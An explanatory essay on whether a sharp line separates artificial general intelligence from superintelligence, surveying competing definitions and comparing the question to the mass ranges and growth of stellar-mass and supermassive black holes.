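# Is There a Sharp Line Between Strong General AI and Superintelligence?

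## What strong general AI and superintelligence mean

Strong general AI, which most of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people at nearly all of that work, and several definitions require it to exceed large organisations as well. The terms describe two stages of one expected development, and writers disagree about whether the second begins at a definite point or emerges gradually from the first. They disagree partly about the machines themselves and partly about what the terms mean. The standard for AGI ranges from the median person to the best experts, and the standard for superintelligence ranges from the best individual to humanity combined.

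Human-level machine intelligence has been a goal of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and the statistician I. J. Good described a far more capable "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising it among computer scientists in 2001. Neither "strong general AI" nor "superintelligence" implies consciousness. Strong general AI refers only to what a system can do, whereas the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for a computer that literally understands things and has a mind, and some writers still use it that way.

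### Three meanings of "sharp"

The claim that a sharp line separates AGI from superintelligence can mean three different things, and each can be true while the others are false.

A sharp line between strong general AI and superintelligence can mean an exact cut-off for applying the word "superintelligence", so that one of two nearly identical systems qualifies and the other does not. In many countries, for example, a person legally becomes an adult at midnight on their eighteenth birthday, though nothing in the person changes that night and growing up takes years before and after.

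A sharp line between strong general AI and superintelligence can mean a jump in ability, where a small change in design, training or computing power produces a large change in what the system can do. For example, a footbridge between two villages becomes usable only when the builders lay the last metre. That jump is real even if the bridge took two years to build, but it doesn't determine exactly when the villages become "well connected".

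A sharp line can also mean a short passage from AGI to superintelligence, even if ability rises smoothly throughout. Dusk lasts about half an hour near the equator and for hours on a midsummer evening in Scotland, but in both places the light fades gradually and no one can name the second at which night begins.

These claims call for different kinds of evidence. Whether ability jumps depends on how AI systems respond to changes in the way people build them. How long it takes to get from strong general AI to superintelligence depends on that and also on money, chips and research effort. An exact cut-off needs no evidence, because anyone can define one.

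*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does just that. The paper grades AI systems on a ladder whose level 5 is superintelligence. For each family of tasks an evaluator takes the machine's average score, subtracts the average score of a group of human experts, and divides by the standard error of the difference. In simplified notation:

$$m = \frac{q_{\text{machine}} - q_{\text{experts}}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

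Here $s$ is the spread of the task-by-task differences and $n$ is the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman once $m$ reaches a fixed value, such as 2 (roughly 95% confidence). Level 5 requires a significant lead over the expert groups in every family and also sets conditions on self-improvement, coordination and embodiment.

The line is exact, but whether a machine crosses it depends partly on the number of tasks in the test. Suppose the machine leads the experts by 1 point on average and the differences have a spread of 10 points. On a test of 100 tasks, $m$ is 1 and the machine fails. On a test of 400 similar tasks, $m$ is 2 and the same machine passes. The formula measures how sure an evaluator can be that the machine leads, but "far exceeds" refers to the size of the lead.

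In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified possible transitions from strong general AI to superintelligence, or "takeoffs", by how long they take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of any of these lengths could be smooth or contain a jump.

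### Which humans count as "human level"

People vary widely in their ability at any kind of intellectual work, so "human level" covers a broad range. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine well-known definitions of AGI and found that common ones don't specify which tasks count or which people the machine has to match. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This suggests a way to measure AGI, but it omits skills without a clear market price, and legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from earning anything.

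The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in a chapter titled *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, mentions another OpenAI definition besides the charter's. Leaked documents reportedly showed that the company's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. This cut-off is exact, but it specifies almost nothing about what the system can do.

Morris and colleagues replaced the single bar with a ladder:

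- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile. The authors called this level "Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper.
- Superhuman: better than 100% of humans. A general system at this level is a superintelligence.

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. For law or surgery, the 50th percentile presumably means the median lawyer or surgeon. A machine at that level in most fields would already have a broader range of skills than any one person. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so a program can play chess better than anyone alive and still rate as Emerging if it does poorly on other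 tasks.

The authors don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. The levels are therefore precise about how well a system must do each task, but vague about how many tasks it must do that well.

The ladder also shows how much two people can differ in what they mean by "AGI". Morris and colleagues place many older definitions at Competent, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits better at Exceptional, two levels higher.

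Other recent definitions use a different human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into the abilities that psychologists test for, tests an AI system on each, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. When the paper came out in October 2025, AI systems could solve roughly half of the assessments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also starts with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

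In a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre distinguishes three grades of AGI. Weak AGI performs a broad range of tasks at the level of an average person. Partial AGI does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. Full AGI does essentially everything at or above the level of top experts, works autonomously, and learns new skills as it goes. Aguirre concedes that this last standard is very high and that no human meets it. It describes the abilities a large group of leading experts would have if they were combined in one mind.

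Few of these writers think AGI has an exact natural cut-off. Aguirre describes the grades as points on continuous spectra. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that both the number of tasks and the skill at each come in degrees, so any starting point for AGI is ultimately arbitrary, though human level is the natural place to draw the line. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time".

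### How far above, and above whom

Definitions of superintelligence have to settle two further matters: the size of the lead, and whether the opponent is a person or a group.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with individuals, but the machine must far outdo each of them, even at that person's own speciality. Good chose this standard because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that met it could design better machines.

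Later writers most often quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes chess programs and other specialised systems. The word "humans" is less definite, since it could mean typical people, the best people, or people working together. Bostrom also had in mind a much higher stage, "strong superintelligence". In the sequence that *Superintelligence 6* lays out, a machine reaches this stage only after passing human level, then a point at which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and then a point at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

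A lead can also take different forms. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the three that Bostrom distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

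*Superintelligent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, defines superhuman performance within a domain more carefully than most sources. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats all humans by a significant margin. Some domains don't allow such a margin. For example, nobody, however intelligent, can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Since no machine could be strongly superhuman in every domain, Arbital requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain, where optimal means that no better performance is possible.

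In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. Such an AI may be only mildly better, and top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. They call an AI "superintelligent" if it is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. They mostly avoid the term AGI because "human level" could mean too many things. They point out that there was no exact day when computers began to play human-level chess, though computers had clearly passed that level by the time one could crush the world champion.

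Aguirre also requires superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality, speed or some other respect. As a minimum, Aguirre asks the reader to picture many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, all running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

Of these definitions, the one by Morris and colleagues sets the lowest bar. A superintelligence must outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't have to do so by a large margin or outperform an organisation. They class a system at the 99th percentile as Exceptional and one slightly better than the best person as a superintelligence.

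Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can still disagree about whether the transition from AGI to superintelligence will be fast if they define the terms differently. Suppose that AI improves at a steady rate. If AGI means matching top experts and superintelligence means being slightly better than them, the transition will be short. If AGI means matching the median person and superintelligence means surpassing all of humanity combined, the transition could take a long time.

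### Ten thousand experts and the technology of 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Shane Legg (June 2026, since revised), is the most developed attempt to say how far apart the two stages lie. Intelligence forms a continuum on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages success over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues aim for two widely separated regions rather than an exact cut-off, so that they can discuss the routes from one to the other.

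They use AGI to mean a system about as intelligent as a single human or, more concretely, one that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Morris and colleagues' Competent level, but the match is loose because Competent refers to the median among people who already have the skill. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are, so a system becomes AGI in their sense when its weaker abilities catch up with the median person's.

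The authors define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts, partly for a practical reason. A single AI may run as millions of copies at once, and it is hard to say whether that is one individual or a crowd. The question matters less if the AI has to outperform even the best group of humans. By their definition, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It should do so in virtually every domain and in at most a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means bettering 200,000 expert-years of work within a year. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The figure is "thousands" of experts in the report's appendix and tens of thousands in the main text, which fits the authors'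 view that the precise threshold is unimportant.

Genewein and colleagues fix the experts' technology at 2010 because people can do more with better instruments, textbooks and software. Without a fixed date, any definition that compares machines with people sets a standard that rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, no machine could ever count as superintelligent, because humans could match it on any task by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for the experts to build one.

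Fixing the comparison at the experts of 2010 has drawbacks. Those experts become less familiar each year, and a machine might outperform them without outperforming a present-day institute with good AI tools. Nobody can run the test either, since it would require tens of thousands of specialists to work for a decade without modern software. The comparison helps people imagine the right order of magnitude, but they could not use it to certify a particular system.

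Other definitions treat tools differently or leave the question open. Morris and colleagues think that whether to compare AI with people who have tools may depend on the task. They note that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would tell us little about whether the car is safe enough, because real drivers have those aids. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* allows the best automated systems to be used in place of human experts as the standard of comparison, so the standard can rise as better systems are built.

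Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that would need no date, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. In this "human obsolescence" test, people may use any tools they like, including the system itself. They rejected the definition for two reasons. First, it could set the bar far higher than intended, since people who work with AI may go on adding something long after the AI alone has outperformed any unaided organisation. Second, the name is misleading, because even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that they find useful.

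### A gap of zero, and a strategy built on one term

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, denies that there is any gap to cross. The argument in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) runs as follows.

1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. There are things that machines could learn and humans cannot. One example comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon scrambled the million or so fibres of a person's optic nerve into a fixed random order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does.
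3. So humans are not general intelligences, and a machine confined to human expertise is only "human-level AI".
4. A true AGI can learn everything that is efficiently learnable. That includes whatever a speed, collective or quality superintelligence does, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

Yampolskiy concludes that the dispute over how fast AI would pass from one to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

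The premise about human limits is plausible, and other evidence in the paper supports it. François Chollet, another AI researcher, observed that people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. However, the conclusion applies only to AGI as Yampolskiy defines it. Almost everybody else uses "AGI" for what he calls human-level AI, so a gap remains, which in his terms is between human-level AI and AGI. He holds that this gap is larger than any difference between AGI and superintelligence.

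A second weakness is that the ability to learn everything describes an agent's scope, not how quickly or how well it learns. Two agents could have the same scope even if one needs a century to master a subject that takes the other an afternoon. Defining strong general AI and superintelligence as equivalent also has no bearing on takeoff, or how many years engineers will need to get from a machine that matches people to one that far exceeds them.

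*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, instead focuses on superintelligence, which it defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and argues that governments should plan for it. Seven months later, *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, argued that the ambiguity of "AGI" feeds unproductive debates and obscures how far away AGI is.

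Superintelligence is arguably a more usable term than strong general AI. Whether a machine has reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with, which tasks it is given and how consistently it must succeed, and small changes to any of these can reverse the answer. A machine vastly better than humans at nearly everything would count as superintelligent under almost any choice of these. But near the threshold, "vastly" and "nearly everything" are no more exact than "human level", so the term doesn't settle where superintelligence begins. Hendrycks's later work suggests that strong general AI was also worth defining more precisely.

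### One system under ten definitions

A system could match the best experts in every field, work without supervision, and learn new subjects as well as any of those experts, yet still not outperform a large research institute that has a few years to work on a hard problem.

| Definition | Where the system lands | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Not ultraintelligent | It equals the cleverest people but does not far surpass them |
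| Bostrom | Probably not superintelligent | It greatly exceeds typical people, but not the best in each field |
| Morris and colleagues | Exceptional AGI, one level below ASI | It is above the 99th percentile but does not beat everyone |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Arguably superhuman, not superintelligent | No one person is as good overall, but groups can compete |
| Aguirre | Full AGI | It works at expert level everywhere, with autonomy and learning |
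| Genewein and colleagues | Between AGI and ASI | It is far above the median person and below large expert groups |
| *A Definition of AGI* | AGI | It exceeds a well-educated adult |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Not superintelligent | It is not vastly better than the best humans |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | Below superintelligence | It has no significant lead over expert groups |
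| Yampolskiy | Human-level AI, not AGI | It stays within human expertise |

None of the ten clearly makes this system a superintelligence, though some come close. Genewein and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and allow that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their two informal categories. For Morris and colleagues, a slight improvement in every field would make the system an ASI, because it would then outperform the best person in each, even though the institute would still beat it comfortably. For Yudkowsky and Soares, much depends on whom the system is compared with. It easily beats any one person across a wide range of tasks, because no physicist is also a leading lawyer, composer and surgeon, but it only matches the best person in each field.

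The description also leaves out how many copies are running, which matters because several of these definitions compare the system with a group. A single copy that equals a top expert can't match an institute, but a million copies that cooperate well might. Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as a single system. They consider a case in which the underlying model stops improving but effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) keeps growing tenfold a year. A developer who could run 1,000 copies at the start could run 100 million five years later. They leave open whether that would amount to superintelligence. If it would, the system in the table could move from AGI to ASI with no change to the model.

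## The comparison with stellar-mass and supermassive black holes

If a developer could turn strong general AI into superintelligence just by running more copies of it, the two would differ in size and perhaps in nothing else. In that case, strong general AI would be like a stellar-mass black hole, which forms when a single star dies, and superintelligence would be like a supermassive black hole, found at the centre of a large galaxy. The same equations describe both kinds of black hole, but the larger can be a hundred million times as heavy.

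People could take the comparison to mean that superintelligence differs from strong general AI only in degree, that the two form separate groups with few systems in between, or that they arise in different ways.

A better-known black hole image goes back to Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of a technological "singularity". *AI and the doomsday scenario* recounts that this image likens the arrival of self-improving AI to crossing an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, from which there is no return. Black holes of every mass have an event horizon, so the image has little to do with the comparison here, which is about how small black holes differ from large ones.

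### One formula for every size

Inside the event horizon, escape would require travelling faster than light. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, Alexander, Hickox and colleagues (2025), in *What drives the growth of black holes*, give the horizon's radius as

$$r = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $M$ is the black hole's mass, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. The radius comes to about 3 km for each solar mass (the mass of the Sun). It grows in proportion to the mass, and the formula has no term that switches on at a particular size.

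Some consequences of size are nonetheless dramatic. Gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on the head, and this difference, the tidal force, stretches the body. For a person of height $h$ at the horizon, the difference in acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{2GMh}{r^3} = \frac{h\,c^6}{4G^2M^2}$$

so a black hole ten times as heavy stretches the person a hundred times less. The table gives rounded values for someone 2 metres tall, in multiples of the Earth's surface gravity ($g$).

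| Mass in Suns | Horizon radius | Stretch at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 km | 21 million $g$ |
| 1,000 | 3,000 km | 2,100 $g$ |
| 100,000 | 300,000 km | 0.2 $g$ |
| 4 million (centre of the Milky Way) | 12 million km | 0.0001 $g$ |
| 6.5 billion (centre of the galaxy M87) | 19 billion km | less than a billionth of a $g$ |

A stellar-mass black hole would tear a traveller apart well before the horizon, but the same traveller could cross the horizon of the supermassive black hole at the centre of the Milky Way without feeling anything. The stretch at the horizon weakens smoothly as mass increases, falling to 1 $g$ at about 46,000 solar masses. Someone able to endure 10 $g$ could cross safely at about 15,000, so the mass at which crossing becomes safe depends partly on the traveller. Similarly, a smooth rise in AI ability could take a government from coping easily to not coping at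 all, at a level that differs between governments.

### Becoming a black hole and becoming a large one

When a massive star runs out of nuclear fuel, it can no longer support its own weight, and its core collapses. According to NASA's *What Are Black Holes?*, no known force can stop the collapse if the core contains more than about three solar masses. A lighter core can become a neutron star, a city-sized ball of extremely dense matter. Near the limit, a little extra mass can turn what would have been an object with a surface into one with an event horizon, so this is a true jump.

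The limit applies only to dead stars. Anything squeezed inside its own horizon radius is a black hole, whatever its mass. NASA's *Types of Black Holes* describes hypothetical primordial black holes, which would have formed in the first second after the Big Bang. Some could have weighed far less than a paperclip.

A black hole that swallows enough gas grows from the stellar range into the supermassive range, passing 100 solar masses, then 100,000, then a million. Its structure stays the same throughout, so no comparable change separates the two ranges. NASA calls the boundaries between the classes approximate and says scientists keep reassessing them.

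Astronomers draw the boundaries in different places. *What Are Black Holes?* starts the supermassive range at 100,000 solar masses, so it would class a black hole of 300,000 solar masses as supermassive. *The Intermediate-Mass Black Hole Reverberation Mapping Project* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) would class it as intermediate, a range it sets at 100 to a million solar masses. *Evidence for Intermediate-Mass Black Holes From Microlensing Signatures in CHIME/FRB catalog 2* (2026) ends the intermediate class at 100,000 and starts the supermassive class at about a million, so this black hole belongs to neither. The disagreement is about labels, since the black hole's mass is the same under all three definitions.

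If AI is like black holes in this respect, any jump comes at or before strong general AI, and where superintelligence begins is a matter of convention. One weakness of this inference is that strong general AI has no obvious counterpart to the event horizon, a single property that every such system has and every lesser system lacks. Some threshold for generality may exist, but researchers would have to find it by studying AI systems.

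The comparison's other weakness is that nobody has a theory of intelligence as well tested as the theory of gravity. Physicists can be confident that nothing special happens at a million solar masses because their theory covers both sides of that figure. The black hole case shows that the range above a threshold can be smooth, but not that this is true of intelligence.

### Two crowded ranges and a thin middle

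Black holes may fall into two groups by mass, with none in between, even though no law of nature forbids intermediate masses. Baird (2022), in *Are there different types of black holes?*, points out that one would expect a continuous range of masses, since a black hole is essentially just matter dense enough to trap light. At that time, though, astronomers had firmly established only the stellar-mass and supermassive kinds.

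Astronomers have certainly found many black holes at both ends of the mass range. In its *GWTC-5.0* announcement, the LIGO–Virgo–KAGRA Collaboration reports 390 gravitational-wave events since 2015. These are ripples in space-time from colliding objects, mostly stellar-mass black holes. At the other end, surveys have collected spectra of millions of galaxies and quasars, which are the bright centres of galaxies whose supermassive black holes are pulling in matter.

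Guo and colleagues reanalysed candidate intermediate-mass black holes from earlier publications and kept 192 with estimated masses below a million Suns. Only four of those are below 100,000. If the supermassive class starts at 100,000 Suns, as NASA has it, nearly the whole sample would count as small supermassive black holes, and the intermediate range would still look almost empty.

Candidates for intermediate-mass black holes, between 100 and 100,000 solar masses, are often disputed. *Compact Objects in Globular Clusters* (2025) says the strongest candidate in the nearby universe is in the star cluster Omega Centauri, where the motions of stars suggest a central black hole of at least about 8,000 solar masses. *Predicting intermediate-mass black hole formation in star clusters with machine learning* (2026) says the data also fit mass spread over a wider region, and that no intermediate-mass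 black hole has yet been "unambiguously confirmed". Three months later, Yu (2026), in *A Wandering 35,000-Solar-Mass Black Hole Fed by a Gravitational Wake*, reported evidence of one drifting through its galaxy and feeding on gas that its gravity gathers behind it.

Gravitational-wave detectors have begun to find black holes at the low end of the intermediate range. In 2019 they picked up GW190521, a merger that left a black hole of about 142 solar masses. The signal contained so few cycles that other researchers have proposed different sources, including the collapse of a cosmic string (a hypothetical defect in space). In November 2023 they picked up a heavier event. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW231123*, estimate that the two merging black holes had masses of about 137 and 103 solar masses, and a combined mass between 190 and 265. The signal lasted only about a tenth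 of a second, and results from the models used to interpret it differ more than usual, but a merger remains the most plausible explanation. If that is right, the resulting black hole is of intermediate mass under all of the definitions above.

*GWTC-5.0* (2026), the catalogue paper behind the announcement, adds several remnants very near the usual lower boundary, with central estimates of 100, 101 and 103 solar masses. The uncertainty on the last runs from 77 to 139, so it could be either a heavy stellar-mass black hole or a light intermediate-mass one under the boundary astronomers chose, which is a round number.

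Intermediate-mass black holes may seem scarce partly because they are hard to detect. The astronomer Kristen Dage, in *Scientists may have found a 'missing-link' black hole*, says it is hard to overstate "how bad we are at finding intermediate mass black holes". According to Guo and colleagues, the most direct way to weigh one is to track the stars or gas around it, but this generally works only within about 33 million light-years because the region its gravity dominates is so small. Mergers of black holes with thousands of solar masses produce gravitational waves at frequencies too low for LIGO to detect.

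Just above 100 solar masses, however, black holes really are scarce, at least among those that merge. Of the mass combinations that the *GWTC-5.0* analysis simulated, the detectors could search the largest volume of space for pairs in which each black hole had 100 solar masses. If such pairs merged as often as lighter ones, the catalogue would contain many of them. How scarce black holes are between 1,000 and 100,000 solar masses remains uncertain.

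For AI, a thin middle would mean that few systems stay for long between strong general AI and superintelligence. The crossing would be fast, but it wouldn't require a jump or an exact cut-off. Observers could also easily mistake missing records of intermediate systems for a lack of such systems. If a company releases one model a year, its models might go from matching top experts to outperforming large institutes in a single release, even though its internal versions had passed through every level in between.

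### How growth can empty the middle

Gas falling towards a black hole heats up and shines, and its light pushes back on the gas behind it. At a certain brightness, called the Eddington limit, this push balances gravity. It is the standard limit on steady accretion (growth by swallowing gas), and it rises in proportion to the black hole's mass. A black hole that feeds at the limit therefore grows exponentially:

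$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{M}{\tau}, \qquad M(t) = M_0\,e^{t/\tau}$$

Here $M_0$ is the starting mass and $\tau$ is the e-folding time, in which the mass grows by a factor of about 2.72. On standard assumptions, $\tau$ is about 50 million years. Growing from 100 to a billion solar masses, a factor of 10 million, takes about 16 e-foldings, or 800 million years. Each tenfold increase takes the same 115 million years.

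Suppose the same number of black holes start growing every million years, and they all grow exponentially at the same steady rate. A census would then find as many between 1,000 and 10,000 solar masses as between 10 million and 100 million, with no gap in between, however large the black holes eventually became.

Growth does leave a gap when its rate rises faster than mass. A black hole in uniform gas can capture gas at a rate proportional to the square of its mass, as long as it stays below the Eddington limit. The table compares the two rules for black holes that start at 100 solar masses with the same growth rate, ignoring the Eddington limit for the square rule. Times are in millions of years.

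| Growth in solar masses | Rate proportional to mass | Rate proportional to mass squared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 115 | 45 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 115 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 115 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 115 | 0.045 |
| 100 to 1 billion, in total | 806 | 50 |

Under the square rule, a black hole spends nine-tenths of its growing time below 1,000 solar masses and does the rest of its growing in the last tenth. If it later runs out of gas, it stays large. Astronomers would find many small black holes, many huge ones and hardly any in between, even though they all grew by the same smooth equation. Real black holes couldn't follow the rule that far, because the Eddington limit would slow their growth.

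The same arithmetic applies to AI on any scale where tenfold steps make sense. If progress is exponential, a tenfold gain above human level takes as long as a tenfold gain below it, so exponential progress alone is no reason to expect a quick transition from strong general AI to superintelligence. A quick transition would require faster-than-exponential growth, and whether AI that improves AI would produce such growth depends on how much extra research effort speeds up progress.

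### Different routes to the same kind of object

Eight hundred million years is an awkward figure for astronomers because, as Guo and colleagues note, black holes of a billion solar masses already existed less than a billion years after the Big Bang, and the first stars had to form and die before their remnants could start growing. Bhowmick (2026), in *Supermassive Black Hole Assembly from Heavy Seeds with Dynamical Friction*, explains that these remnants, or "light seeds", of around 100 solar masses would have had to feed above the Eddington limit for several hundred million years.

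A "heavy seed" would have a head start because it would form when a gas cloud in the early universe collapsed directly into a black hole of 10,000 to 100,000 solar masses, without first making ordinary stars. Growing from 100,000 to a billion solar masses at the Eddington limit takes about 460 million years. But heavy seeds are probably rare. The gas may have to be free of elements heavier than helium and exposed to strong ultraviolet light, because otherwise it tends to break up into smaller clumps.

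Astronomers haven't settled how the first massive black holes formed. *Light, heavy, primordial* (2026) compared several models with observations of the early universe and could rule out only one, in which light seeds never exceed the Eddington limit. Light seeds with faster feeding, heavy seeds and primordial black holes all remained possible. In November, *Black Hole Seeds and Little Red Dots* (2026) still called the origin of these black holes a major open question. It proposed using the James Webb Space Telescope to count black holes of 1 to 10 million solar masses in roughly the first 550 million years of the universe, too early for steady growth from light seeds to have produced them.

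If most supermassive black holes grew from heavy seeds, then most were never stellar-mass black holes. Similarly, superintelligence might come from a new design that never passes through a stage anyone would call strong general AI. A line between the two would then mark a difference in origin.

Origin and size don't always correspond, though, as black holes show. In some very massive stars, light in the core turns into pairs of particles, which lowers the pressure and leads to an explosion that either destroys the star or blows off much of its mass. Because of this "pair instability", collapsing stars should rarely leave black holes of about 60 to 130 solar masses. This gap has a physical cause but lies far below the supermassive range.

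Yet the heavier of the two black holes in GW231123 lies in or above the gap, and the lighter one could fall almost anywhere in it. Abac and colleagues infer that ordinary stellar collapse alone can't explain the pair. Xia, Wang and Qin (2026), in *How do the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's Heavy Black Holes Form?*, searched an earlier catalogue for intermediate-mass black holes that spin slowly, as those from collapsed stars tend to, and found no evidence of such a group. Slowly spinning black holes become very rare above about 65 solar masses. The intermediate-mass black holes in the data spin fast, which fits a history of repeated mergers. The LIGO–Virgo–KAGRA Collaboration reports two mergers from late 2024 that probably involved black holes formed in earlier mergers.

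An astronomer who knew only about stellar collapse would have predicted a nearly empty range of black hole masses, but repeated mergers put black holes there. Similarly, an obstacle that stops one method of improving AI, such as training ever larger models, might not affect another. So a forecast of a gap in AI capability is reliable only if the forecaster has considered the methods that could fill it.

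According to general relativity, two isolated black holes with the same mass, spin and electric charge are identical, whatever their history. But two AI systems with equal scores on every available test could still work differently inside and behave differently on a new task. A difference in origin could therefore matter more for AI than for black holes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Astronomers can rank black holes by size because mass is a single number with an agreed unit. There is no agreement on whether intelligence is a single number, and current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A system could be the equivalent of supermassive in one subject and stellar-mass in another, though a black hole can't be both.

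Mass also adds up almost perfectly. In one merger listed in *GWTC-5.0*, black holes with a combined mass of about 104 Suns left a remnant of about 100, and gravitational waves carried off the rest. By contrast, running more copies of an AI system makes the whole system larger, but not necessarily better at everything. A thousand copies could check a thousand separate contracts a thousand times as fast as one copy, but they might be little better than one at finding an idea that no single copy can reach.

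A black hole also cannot redesign itself. Its mass affects how fast it grows, but the rule relating mass to growth rate stays fixed. An AI system that does AI research could change its own growth rule, for instance by finding a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power. The growth curves of black holes are therefore no evidence of how long superintelligence would take to arrive.

Finally, astronomers can study many black holes, of different masses and from different ages of the universe, and they still disagree about how the supermassive ones formed. AI researchers have no superintelligent systems to study, so they can't yet check whether the range just below superintelligence contains many systems or none.

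## The case that the line is fuzzy

Even with a complete record of AI systems at every level of ability, researchers would have to decide which ones to call superintelligent. Several writers think this question has no exact answer. In their view, some systems would clearly qualify and others clearly wouldn't, but nobody could settle the cases in between.

Aguirre places the stages on continuous spectra but still finds their names useful because they mark levels at which AI's effects on society change. Genewein and colleagues define their thresholds only loosely because the Legg-Hutter score is continuous.

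The case for a fuzzy line needs two claims. The first is that intelligence lies on a continuous scale, and the second is that neither nature nor common usage sets one definite point on that scale as the line. The second claim is needed because a continuous scale can still have a sharp line. Water at sea level boils at a definite temperature because the water changes suddenly there, and a fairground ride can have a minimum height of exactly 1.2 metres because somebody made that rule.

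Chess shows that exact measurement does little to sharpen the line. It has fixed rules, numerical ratings and records of the games, yet Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, could not name a day when computers reached human level. Programs were beating club players long before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the date depends on which human is the standard. Even with one person as the standard, a program might win 48% of its games against them one month and 52% the next, with no obvious day when it reached their level.

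Bostrom (2026) concedes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence, only a gradual process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event to keep the model simple, and gives no precise definition of AGI or superintelligence because the argument doesn't depend on one. If the process is gradual, the date could be unclear even if everyone agreed which system was the first superintelligence. A company might finish training the system in March, use it internally until August, start selling it in September, and wait two years for most of its customers to rely on it.

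### One slightly better system at a time

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that more evidence could settle from cases that no evidence could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If no possible method would settle the question, it stays open because the word "obese" is vague. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know whether an AI system outperforms research chemists can run more tests. But if the evaluator knows exactly how large the system's lead is and still can't say whether it is large enough for "far exceeds", more tests won't help.

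The term is ambiguous when writers compare superintelligence with different groups of people. They can remove the ambiguity by saying which group they mean, but each definition will still be vague because it will have borderline cases.

The classic argument about vague words is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either.

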